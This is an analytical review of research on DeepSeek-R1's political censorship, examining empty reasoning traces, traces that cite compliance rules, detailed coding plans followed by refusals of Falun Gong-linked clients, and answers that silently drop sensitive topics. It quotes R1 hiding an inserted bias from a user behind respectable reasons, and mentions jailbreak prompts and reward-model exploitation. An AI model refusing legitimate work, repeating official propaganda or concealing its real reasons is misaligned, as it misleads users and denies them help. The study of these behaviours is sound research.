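# What DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces show about its political censorship

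## How R1 produces its reasoning and how it was trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers a question, and it shows these steps to the user. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so outsiders can run R1 themselves and collect what it writes. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) treated this openness as the basis for a new field of study and examined R1's reasoning on cultural and safety questions, among many others.

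R1 is also censored. On subjects that are taboo in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, it often declines to answer or repeats the government's position. Chinese regulations require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to produce nothing that may harm national security, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recount in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. It is much less clear how DeepSeek trained R1 to meet these requirements. Because R1 prints its reasoning, that text is the natural place to look for evidence.

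Researchers have reported three patterns in R1's responses to politically sensitive questions. Sometimes R1 leaves its reasoning block empty and goes straight to the final answer, which researchers call thought suppression. Sometimes its reasoning includes rules about what may be said. And sometimes it prepares a full reply in its reasoning, then withholds it from the final answer. Each pattern suggested a different kind of censorship to the researchers who found it. To judge these interpretations, readers need to know what the reasoning text is and which training steps could have shaped it.

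### The trace and the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on all the text so far, and adds one of them to the text. R1 produces its reasoning and its final answer in a single run. The reasoning trace begins with an opening think tag, a short marker in angle brackets, and ends with a closing think tag. The final answer comes after that.

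The layout goes back to R1's predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account by DeepSeek's own team, describe a template that told R1-Zero to put its reasoning between the tags and then give the answer. A sum in the article's supplement shows the format at its simplest. The question is how much 5+4 makes. After the opening tag comes "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4", then the addition, then the closing tag. Below it the solution starts afresh, neatly laid out, with the 9 in a box. (DeepSeek gave this specimen to another of its models as a pattern for generating training data, so it illustrates the format and is not R1's own output.)

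If *q* is the question, *t* the trace and *a* the answer, the probability of the whole response is

P(*t*, *a* | *q*) = P(*t* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *t*)

and the same weights supply both factors. The answer depends on the trace, because the trace is part of the text from which R1 computes each later token. But nothing in the formula obliges the answer to follow from the trace. Training can make a refusal the likeliest continuation even after a trace full of facts. The closing tag, too, is a token that R1 has learned to place, so the length of the trace is itself a product of training. Short traces are ordinary on easy questions: DeepSeek reports in the supplement that R1 tends to use fewer than 100 tokens on a sum like 1+1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems. Brevity alone is therefore weak evidence of censorship.

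### Weights, service filters and the smaller models called R1

DeepSeek's app may leave a political question unanswered for either of two reasons. The model may have been trained to decline, in which case the behaviour is in its weights and persists on any computer that runs them. Or a service filter, which is separate software on the company's servers, may have blocked the question or deleted the reply. The filter is not included when someone downloads the model.

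DeepSeek runs such a filter on its official service and describes it in the supplement. The system checks each user question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the dialogue to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, along with eleven safety standards. One of these requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. Depending on V3's assessment, the system can retract the dialogue.

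The team measured the filter's effect on 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. R1 rejected 5.6 per cent of them without the filter and 27.3 per cent with it. When the team added jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a model into answering questions it would otherwise refuse, R1 rejected 1.9 per cent without the filter and 87.3 per cent with it. These were general safety questions, so the figures don't measure how often R1 refuses political ones, but they show that counting refusals on the official service could badly mislead someone studying the weights.

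In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues studied such filters from the outside by sending 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to five Chinese chat services and intercepting the traffic between server and browser. They found services blocking the user's input, the model's output and web searches. Sometimes a service generated part or all of a reply and then replaced it with an error message, while the intercepted traffic still contained nearly the whole text. They tested DeepSeek's chat with V3, not R1, so their results describe the company's service and not R1's weights. A reply removed this way is easy to confuse with a reasoning trace whose contents the final answer withholds, but outside software removes the reply after the model has written it, whereas R1 itself writes both the full trace and the evasive answer.

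Researchers use the name "R1" for more than one model. Full R1 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights), of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek also released six distilled R1 models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It made them by training four existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family on outputs prepared with R1. The distilled models need far less hardware than full R1, and researchers often use them in its place. For example, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) is presented as a study of DeepSeek-R1 but analyses the distilled Qwen-14B and Llama-8B models. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* labels the distilled Llama model "DeepSeek-R1-8B".

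The loose naming may do little harm in work on reasoning or text classification, but it matters more in work on censorship, because a distilled model retains what it had already learned about Chinese politics from Alibaba's or Meta's training. A Llama-based model's open answers about Tiananmen are therefore poor evidence about full R1, as are a Qwen-based model's refusals.

A finding about R1's censorship initially applies only to the model and host that the researchers tested. DeepSeek's own service runs full R1 with DeepSeek's filter, while another company's servers run it with whatever that company has added. Researchers can rule out a filter only by running a copy they control themselves.

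### DeepSeek's account of the training

DeepSeek has described R1's training in Guo, Yang and colleagues' preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the team expanded in January 2026, and in the Nature article of September 2025 with its supplement. The later accounts are fuller because peer reviewers pressed for detail, including on the training data and on safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. However, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data. The description of the training stages below relies entirely on DeepSeek's own accounts.

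DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-V3-Base to continue text, using 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. It then developed two lines of models from this base, one leading to the chat model V3 and the other to R1. DeepSeek also used V3 repeatedly to supply and edit training examples for the R1 line.

On V3-Base the team first trained R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and an update to the weights makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of outputs for each question and compares them with one another. Output *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives the advantage

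*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast. Each output includes both the reasoning trace and the final answer, so a reward based only on the answer also changes the probability of the trace.

R1-Zero received rewards, set by fixed rules, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the tags. Neither reward concerned harmlessness or politics. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

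To train R1 itself, the team went back to V3-Base and began with a small round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. To make the few thousand examples, which it calls "cold-start" data, the team sampled several solutions per problem from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest on that pattern, and people checked the results. One aim was a first-person voice. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that these vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate human-like intelligence. The warning also applies to political traces. When one of them reads like a person weighing what to disclose,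 DeepSeek chose at least the tone.

Next came reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The supplement lists 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, all with answers that a machine can check. The team also rewarded the model for keeping its trace in one language, accepting slightly worse coding performance to make the trace easier to read. This reward acted directly on the trace's style, not its content.

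The team used the model from this stage mainly to generate data for a second, much larger round of SFT. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint, this round started again from V3-Base. Anything the earlier stages had taught could therefore reach the final R1 only through the 804,745 training examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning samples. To get them, the team drew several responses per prompt from the previous stage's model and kept the correct ones. It also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

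The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and what DeepSeek calls "self-cognition". For these, the team followed the method it had used for V3 and reused parts of V3's SFT data. Questions about history or government would most likely belong in this portion, though DeepSeek does not break it down by political topic.

For some tasks, the team created training traces by prompting V3 to write a chain of thought before answering, and human annotators checked the accuracy of the results. One printed example is for a poem that had to end with the words "was tentacles all along". The trace contains ideas for sea creatures, a treasure hunt and a rhyme scheme, and the verses follow it. So on topics outside mathematics and code, R1 learned to reason partly by imitating text that a different model had written.

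DeepSeek supplied no reasoning for simpler queries, such as "hello", the supplement's example, so some SFT samples trained R1 to answer without thinking first. DeepSeek does not say how many of these samples there were or whether they contained an empty pair of think tags or no tags, and it does not mention political questions among them. It is reasonable to conjecture that DeepSeek also left out the reasoning for questions about Tiananmen, but this is undocumented.

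The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests. Fixed rules still scored the reasoning problems. For the general requests, the team used two reward models (models trained to grade responses), one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It had trained the harmlessness grader on 106,000 labelled prompts, and the prompts for this stage included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. Training with this grader works as safety reinforcement learning (safety RL), which rewards responses judged harmless and penalises others. The team used the two graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. It is wary of long training against such graders because a model can learn to exploit their flaws.

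According to the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint, the helpfulness grader scored only the final answer, while the harmlessness grader scored the reasoning and the answer together. A trace that spelled out forbidden material could therefore lower R1's reward even if the answer contained none. DeepSeek does not disclose whether the labels used to train the harmlessness grader treated politically sensitive content as harmful.

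The pressure on the trace did not make it as safe as the answer. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests where a higher score is safer, R1 without the service filter scored 58.0 per cent when the evaluation hid the trace and 35.0 per cent when it did not. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this test largely to copyright, such as requests for song lyrics. Even so, the gap means that R1's traces often contained material that HarmBench's graders objected to and that the final answers lacked, on subjects unrelated to China.

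DeepSeek states in the supplement that it trained the distilled models with SFT only, not reinforcement learning, on the same set of about 800,000 samples. It describes the samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", but by its own account they came from the intermediate model, V3 and V3's older data, all before the last stage began. A distilled model that refuses a political question must therefore have learned to do so from the SFT samples or from its original Qwen or Llama training, not from R1's final round of safety RL.

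## Empty reasoning blocks and the case for memorised answers

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked full R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The model opened its reasoning block, closed it at once and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." It also left the reasoning block empty when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, but then wrote a paragraph about China's sacred territory, national reunification and the leadership of the Communist Party.

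These responses illustrate the two kinds of censored answer that the team describes in R1: refusals, and stock statements that praise China without answering the question. The team gathered 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored in these ways and that three American models had not flagged as harmful. R1 gave a stock statement in response to 97.3 per cent of them and refused the other 2.7 per cent. Because both definitions require an empty trace, the collection can't show how often R1 evades a question after reasoning about it, but it does show that thought suppression is common in full R1. On a separate set of 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored every answer on 66 subjects.

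Two groups have interpreted this pattern, both working with distilled R1 models. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 2025 workshop poster, Rager, Wendler and colleagues take thought suppression in the distilled Llama 70B as a sign that the model has memorised responses in line with the Communist Party's positions. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) suggest that the distilled Qwen models censor the reasoning process itself, in addition to ordinary refusal.

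R1 may be reciting memorised answers when it leaves its reasoning block empty. It normally uses the block to recall facts, compare possibilities and decide what to say, but on some politically sensitive questions it writes nothing there and still produces a fluent reply in an official register. The wording also recurs. Asked about Tiananmen, full R1 gave a one-sentence refusal, followed by a sentence about being an AI assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. The distilled Qwen-7B gave Cyberey and Evans the same two sentences when they asked which foreign laboratories might help to date the first COVID-19 cases. A model that composed each refusal afresh would be unlikely to use the same words on such different subjects.

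Some replies don't fit the question. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, Qwen-7B produced an empty trace and began its answer with "In China, we adhere to the core socialist values", although the question had not mentioned China.

### Political and harmful requests compared

Stock phrases alone would be weak evidence, since most chat models use them to refuse. Cyberey and Evans compared how the distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters responded to 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. Each prompt ended with the opening think tag, and the model generated the rest. They then searched the final answers for refusal phrases and counted the empty traces. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

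| Distilled model | Prompts | Refused (%) | Empty trace (%) | Refused with empty trace (%) | Share of refusals with empty trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Sensitive | 24.95 | 59.79 | 24.81 | 99 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Harmful | 6.63 | 1.95 | 0.97 | 15 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Harmless | 1.60 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 38 |
| Qwen-7B | Sensitive | 32.44 | 75.26 | 31.48 | 97 |
| Qwen-7B | Harmful | 23.00 | 5.07 | 4.29 | 19 |
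| Qwen-7B | Harmless | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Qwen-32B | Sensitive | 43.57 | 74.78 | 41.58 | 95 |
| Qwen-32B | Harmful | 25.73 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 10 |
| Qwen-32B | Harmless | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 11 |

(The shares for harmless prompts rest on ten refusals or fewer per model.)

For Qwen-32B, the percentages correspond to 634 refusals of sensitive prompts, of which 605 had an empty trace:

41.58 / 43.57 ≈ 95 per cent

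It refused 132 harmful prompts, and only 13 of those refusals had an empty trace:

2.53 / 25.73 ≈ 10 per cent

Whether these models reason before refusing varies with the subject of the request. With the same settings, Qwen-7B usually reasons before it refuses a harmful request but almost never before it refuses a political one. When the researchers asked it for a graphic description of medieval torture, it wrote several paragraphs about why someone might want this and how to decline politely, and only then refused. The missing reasoning therefore can't be explained by supposing that a refusal needs no working out, and the models must have learned the two kinds of refusal from different examples or at least in different ways.

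Most of the sensitive prompts come from a collection by the software-testing company Promptfoo, whose engineer Webster had already used missing reasoning to detect canned refusals in full R1 in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83 per cent of the prompts in this collection. Many of them ask for something harmful in a Chinese setting, such as how to get round media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages. The refusal rates for sensitive prompts are therefore partly ordinary safety refusals. But harmfulness hardly explains the empty traces, because the 513 plainly harmful prompts did not produce them.

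The mixture does weaken another of Cyberey and Evans's conclusions, that DeepSeek seems to have put political sensitivity ahead of safety and ethics. The higher refusal rate on sensitive prompts depends on which prompts each set contains. The distilled models also never went through the safety RL that DeepSeek gave full R1, so their refusals are weak evidence of the company's priorities.

### Empty traces without a refusal

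Many empty traces lead to an answer that contains no refusal phrase. Subtracting the fifth column of the table from the fourth gives 34.98 per cent of sensitive prompts for Qwen-1.5B, 43.78 for Qwen-7B and 33.20 for Qwen-32B. (Cyberey and Evans write "more than 44%" in their text, slightly above even the highest of these.)

The subject seems to influence whether the model refuses after an empty trace. Refusals with an empty trace were most common on Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution, the Tiananmen protests and Xi Jinping's personal wealth, while empty traces without a refusal were most common on Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has a set position that a model can repeat. When the researchers asked Qwen-32B about the geopolitical consequences of an invasion of Taiwan, it replied that there is no so-called "Taiwan issue" and that China is committed to peaceful development.

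A count of refusals would miss these answers, which are more interesting evidence for memorisation than refusals are. A single refusal sentence is easy to memorise, but producing a whole paragraph of policy on the right subject takes more, and the paragraphs differ from one question to the next. When asked how to propose direct elections, Qwen-7B generated praise for China's electoral system. When asked about healthcare workers who opposed zero-COVID measures, Qwen-32B generated praise for the pandemic policy and the workers' dedication.

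### The token after the opening tag

In the distilled models the choice between reasoning and silence comes down to one token. If a double line break follows the opening think tag, the model closes the block immediately. If a single line break follows, it starts to reason. Cyberey and Evans used this to define a suppression score:

score = P(double line break) − P(single line break)

A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means it is certain to reason. They measured this score on Qwen-7B and found a direction in the model's internal activations that they could use to make it reason more or less often.

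At this point the model has read the question and the opening tag but has written nothing. The question and the weights alone must therefore make a double line break likely, and the model cannot have considered in writing whether the subject was safe to discuss. This strongly supports the interpretation's claim about reasoning. Its claim about memory needs more evidence, because an answer without a reasoning trace may still be newly composed. DeepSeek's V3, like any ordinary chat model, answers every question without a trace.

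### Does an empty trace cause refusal?

Rager and colleagues tested how well an empty trace identifies a refusal in the distilled Llama 70B. Across 300 responses the recall was 0.96, meaning that 96 per cent of the refusals had an empty trace. The precision was 0.60, so 60 per cent of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. If half of the 300 were refusals, then 144 of those 150 had an empty trace, and so did 96 of the 150 other responses:

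144 / 0.60 = 240 empty traces, and 240 − 144 = 96

Distilled Qwen-32B behaved similarly on Cyberey and Evans's sensitive prompts, refusing after about 56 per cent of its empty traces. In both models, then, nearly every political refusal came without reasoning, but so did many answers that were not refusals.

Rager and colleagues also claim that the empty trace itself pushes the model towards refusing. To test this they used 100 everyday questions, about chocolate chip cookies, chess and the like, and forced the trace to be empty. The model refused 3 of the 100. They then compared two possible first words of the final answer, "Sorry" and "Okay", by their logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. With *d* = logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay), they calculated

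*S* = *d* with an empty trace / *d* with a normal trace

and obtained 3.43 ± 1.21. They read a value above 1 as a greater tendency to refuse.

That holds only if *d* is positive with a normal trace. If *d* is 1, "Sorry" is 2.7 times as likely as "Okay", and an empty trace raises *d* to 3.43, which makes "Sorry" about 31 times as likely. If *d* is −1, "Sorry" is about 0.37 times as likely as "Okay", and the same *S* lowers *d* to −3.43 and the ratio to about 0.03, so the empty trace makes refusal less likely. A negative starting value is quite plausible for a question about cookies, and *S* alone does not show which case applies.

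The choice of word is also a problem. Rager and colleagues picked "Sorry" because it often begins a refusal, rather than "I am", which is common in any context, but the canned refusal that recurs across R1 models begins "I am sorry". The causal claim therefore remains unproven. The 3 refusals in 100 do show that removing the trace seldom makes this model refuse a harmless question, so an empty trace cannot by itself account for the political refusals.

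### Skipped reasoning on other questions

R1 can skip its reasoning for reasons unrelated to politics. DeepSeek warns in *Update README.md*, a change to the usage notes on R1's model page, that R1 models "tend to bypass thinking pattern" on "certain queries", which can worsen their performance, but it doesn't identify the queries. DeepSeek also trained R1 on some simple prompts with no reasoning in the example responses, so an empty trace might mean only that R1 treats a question as easy.

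Cyberey and Evans's results on harmless prompts count against the idea that the models skip reasoning only when a question is easy. The Qwen models skipped it on 1.6 to 3.0 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 60 to 75 per cent of the sensitive ones. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and bare greetings might well produce more empty traces. But few people would call the consequences of a war over Taiwan an easy question, and a model that skipped reasoning only on easy questions would have reasoned about it.

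A better version of the objection accepts that R1 treats political questions differently but disputes the reason. If DeepSeek left the reasoning out of its political examples too, R1 would have learned to omit the trace when it learned the approved answer, without anyone intending to suppress its thinking. This fits Rager and colleagues' memorisation reading very well. It fits less well with the idea of an additional form of censorship, because the suppression would be a side effect of how DeepSeek laid out the examples.

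An experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes such a side effect credible. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored responses about Taiwan, with their empty reasoning traces. When they added 30 of these responses, the model gave censored answers to 95.5 per cent of 200 Taiwan questions it had not seen in training. With ten, the figure was 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent if all ten used the same refusal sentence. As the team added more censored responses, the model also began to leave out its reasoning on science questions.

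The experiment also shows that the answers are "memorised" only in a loose sense. The fine-tuned model can't have stored replies to 200 questions it wasn't trained on. It had learned to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of question. Full R1 generalises in a similar way across languages. When the team translated its 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.57 per cent of them in Chinese, 81.34 per cent in Korean and 61.16 per cent in Farsi, nearly always with a stock statement. DeepSeek seems unlikely to have written approved answers in Farsi. R1 probably learned some refusals and slogans word for word, and assembles the rest from familiar phrases to suit the subject.

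### Conflicting results on the distilled models

Naseh and colleagues also ran their 10,030 prompts through all six distilled models and found almost no censorship, with rates between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent. In most of the censored cases, the models produced some reasoning before refusing. These findings are hard to reconcile with the empty traces that Cyberey and Evans found on at least 60 per cent of sensitive prompts in three of the same models, or with the results on the distilled Llama 70B.

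The prompts differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. The way the trace begins is a more likely cause. To keep the model from skipping its reasoning, DeepSeek recommends starting every response with the think tag and a single line break. That line break replaces the token that the suppression score depends on. Cyberey and Evans supplied only the tag. If Naseh and colleagues, or the software they used, added the line break too, they would have eliminated most of the empty traces before counting them. This is a conjecture, but any measurement of thought suppression depends on this detail. It may matter less for later models. According to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces for R1-0528, an updated version of R1, users no longer need to force the model to reason.

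R1 can also repeat the official line when its reasoning trace isn't empty. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark study on Taiwan's sovereignty, quotes R1 traces that call Taiwan an inseparable part of China "since ancient times".

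## Traces that cite rules, and traces that the final answer contradicts

When R1 does reason about a politically sensitive subject, its trace sometimes includes rules about what the answer may contain. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) posted an early example that the journalist Jon Keegan had seen. In it, R1 wrote that it could not refer to outside reports critical of China and needed to emphasise ethnic unity, legal protections and development in Xinjiang. It also wrote, "Avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant."

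One of the Taiwan traces in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* has a similar tone: "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle." R1 failed all ten of the benchmark's questions in both Chinese and English, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model passed five in Chinese. The study concludes that R1's stronger reasoning came with more thorough censorship because propaganda had become part of the reasoning.

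These traces suggest that R1 learned rules in training, recalls them when a sensitive subject comes up, and writes an answer that follows them. If so, anyone could work out the rules by reading enough traces.

The two examples fit this explanation but can't establish it. Willison's post leaves out Keegan's question and where the model was running. A host can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's question. If those instructions mentioned compliance, R1 could have repeated them in its trace without having learned any such rule in training. The "must" in the Taiwan trace is even weaker evidence, because Chinese official prose is full of such phrases and a model that imitates it will produce them too.

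### The list of forbidden topics

Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, tried to elicit R1's rules directly by writing the first few words of its trace and letting the model continue. When the opening claimed knowledge of the subject, R1 described the 1989 protests frankly, including the demands for free speech, the use of martial law and a death toll estimated in the thousands. When the opening concerned forbidden subjects, R1 listed seven things it should not mention: the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong, Uighur separatists, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang.

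Rager and Bau suggested none of these topics themselves. They think such audits can reveal censored subjects that a user didn't know about, and that avoiding any mention of Chinese government misconduct may be one of the model's first priorities. But they caution that "we do not yet fully understand the causal connection" between the lists and the model's behaviour.

That caution matters because the researchers had already supplied most of the claim in their opening. They wrote, in the first person as R1, that fine-tuning had taught it not to discuss sensitive topics, and they introduced a list of points to leave out of every answer. R1 only had to fill in the topics. Any model trained on news and encyclopedias could probably do that, since most accounts of Chinese censorship mention Tiananmen, Tibet and Taiwan. One check would be to give the same opening to an American model whose developer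 had no reason to forbid these subjects. If that model wrote a similar list, the list would reflect general knowledge about China. Rager and Bau don't report such a comparison.

R1 can also adopt a motive that someone else wrote. In a case study in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a prejudiced reason for excluding Einstein into R1's reasoning, and R1 then produced lists without him. When asked a follow-up question, it wrote in one trace, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias", and gave the user respectable reasons instead, such as a focus on the twentieth century. The case study covers only two samples, but it shows that a confession in a trace can come from inserted text.

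The list also changed with the language. Given the same opening in Chinese, R1 wrote five entries about misconduct by the government, by the Communist Party, in policies or laws, in historical events, and in cultural or social matters. None mentioned Tiananmen or Taiwan. If R1 were reproducing a fixed list of rules, the two versions should agree more closely. DeepSeek might have trained it on different rules in each language, but the Chinese entries are variations on one phrase, which looks more like a list generated on the spot than one learned in training.

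It is also unclear which model generated these traces. Rager and Bau call it "DeepSeek R1" and offer a notebook for repeating the test on Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. Full R1 is far too large for an ordinary Colab session, so unless the notebook used a copy hosted elsewhere, the traces probably came from a distilled model, like the Llama 70B that Rager and colleagues later studied and also called DeepSeek-R1.

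Rager and Bau contrast R1's frank account with an evasive answer that may have come from a filter on DeepSeek's chat service rather than from the model's weights. The answer reads, "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet", and proposes a chat about maths, coding and logic instead. It differs from the canned refusals common in R1 models and resembles the out-of-scope message that Ablove and colleagues saw the chat service put in place of blocked replies. Rager and Bau take the contrast as a sign of how far a model's answers can depart from its knowledge, but a filter may account for part of the difference in this example.

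The audit shows that R1 associates these subjects with prohibition and can recall facts about at least one of them, but not that it applies a rule when it refuses an ordinary question. R1 often writes no reasoning for such questions, so the trace contains no rule for the answer to follow.

### Detailed plans followed by a refusal

R1's trace sometimes reveals more than its answer. The clearest cases come from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike was mainly studying whether politically sensitive terms make R1 write less secure code, and found that some do, but it also recorded R1's refusals.

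CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model directly, without DeepSeek's app or API. It combined 50 programming tasks with system prompts that described the client, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. These details were irrelevant to the programming. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, which gave 250 responses for each description of the client. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it.

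CrowdStrike then read the traces that came before the refusals. They contained detailed plans for the task, often with system requirements and pieces of code, and occasionally discussed the client. In the trace that CrowdStrike quotes, R1 called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and wrote that helping "might be against policies", but then wrote that it would focus on the technical side because the user had asked for technical help. Its final answer, however, was only "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike calls this behaviour an "intrinsic kill switch".

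According to CrowdStrike, R1 reasons openly about the request, and the suppression comes when it starts to answer. The quoted trace fits this account well. It is also evidence against the idea that R1 refuses because it has consulted a rule, because R1 mentioned a possible rule but decided to do the task, and then refused anyway.

R1 can refuse despite its plan because the words "Falun Gong" are still in the text when it begins its answer. CrowdStrike tested the model without external filters, so R1 itself wrote both the plan and the refusal. CrowdStrike argues from this that the behaviour must be in the weights.

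But the test can't show which stage of training produced the refusal. The published weights combine the effects of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 might have learned to refuse by imitating examples or because a reward model penalised other answers, and its output could be identical either way. CrowdStrike suggests, as a possible explanation, that DeepSeek added special training steps to satisfy Chinese regulations. It also reports that its findings for full R1 largely held for the distilled Llama 70B, but it doesn't give that model's refusal rate.

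R1 refused 45 per cent of the requests, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of those refusals followed a detailed plan. It also doesn't say how R1 treated the Islamic State, which was another of the clients in its test. If R1 planned code for the Islamic State in the same way and then refused, the pattern would be a feature of its refusals in general, not of political censorship. By contrast, when the distilled Qwen-7B refused to describe medieval torture, its answer followed from its trace.

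Naseh and colleagues collected thousands of full R1's censored answers, but they included only answers with empty traces, so they would have excluded the cases in which R1 wrote long plans for CrowdStrike. The requests also differed. CrowdStrike asked for code, and DeepSeek had trained R1 intensively to reason about programming. R1 may therefore have reasoned because the task was programming and refused because the client was Falun Gong. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking the same copy of R1 for an essay and a program on the same subject.

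### Answers that leave out the topic

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for a less obvious form of suppression, in which R1 discusses a subject in its trace but leaves it out of the answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each topic as a "social issue in China".

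For comparison, they chose 20 topics unrelated to China, including the Nord Stream pipeline leak, the US Capitol riot and global warming. For these they left "in China" out of the request.

Twelve of the 646 topics got no reply. The API rejected four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned an empty response for the other eight. For the remaining 634, Qiu and colleagues split each topic into keywords and compared how many of them appeared in the trace and in the answer:

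relevance score = (topic keywords in the answer / topic keywords in the trace) × 100

One of the comparison topics was "Internet censorship in Iran". Suppose that the keywords are "internet", "censorship" and "Iran", and that all three appear in the trace but only "internet" and "Iran" appear in the answer. The score is then

(2 / 3) × 100 ≈ 67

An answer with none of the three would score 0.

Seventy-two of the sensitive topics scored 0, meaning that the trace contained at least one keyword and the answer contained none. That is 11.4 per cent of the 634 replies, or 11.1 per cent of all 646 topics, which is the figure in the paper. Zero scores were most common on the legal system, politics and history, and mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the 22 topics on technology and science or the 15 on the environment and rural issues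 scored 0.

Qiu and colleagues interpret this as censorship at the level of meaning. They think sensitive material often appears in R1's reasoning but is then removed or rephrased in the final answer. Such an answer could mislead a user more than a refusal would, because it looks complete.

None of the 20 comparison topics scored 0 either, but with so few topics that means little. If they had the same underlying rate as the sensitive ones, the chance of seeing no zeros would still be

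(1 − 0.114)²⁰ ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. The team's statistical tests are better evidence. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, and ran it separately for broad themes and specific events. The comparison topics had higher relevance scores in both cases, with p = 0.029 for themes and p = 0.001 for events.

These results make it unlikely that the difference is due to chance, but they don't show that political sensitivity caused it. The comparison topics differ in other ways. Many are famous events with distinctive names, and an answer about the Nobel Prize in Physics can hardly avoid the word "physics". Uncensored Chinese topics would have made a better comparison. The technology and environment topics partly provide one, since they concern China and produced no zeros, but there are only 37 of them.

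### Problems with comparing traces and answers

The first difficulty is that the team had access to full R1 only through DeepSeek's API, which runs DeepSeek's own software. The four error messages almost certainly came from a filter, and DeepSeek's API documentation lists content filters as one reason part of a response may be missing. If such a filter replaced an answer with a stock message but left the trace unchanged, the topic would score 0, just as it would if R1 itself had avoided the subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether anything intervenes between the trace and the answer. Rerunning the 72 topics on a private copy of full R1 would help settle this.

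The score also depends on exact words. One of the 646 topics was "VPN", a tool for getting round internet blocks. An answer from R1 that used only the technology's full Chinese name, never the abbreviation, would score 0 even if it was on topic. An answer that named the subject and then repeated the government's position could score 100. The method can therefore count a paraphrase as censorship and miss propaganda. At least some of the 72 cases are real evasions, since the team shows an answer that is plainly unrelated to the question. But the team classified the cases by keyword and doesn't report how many a human reader would call evasive.

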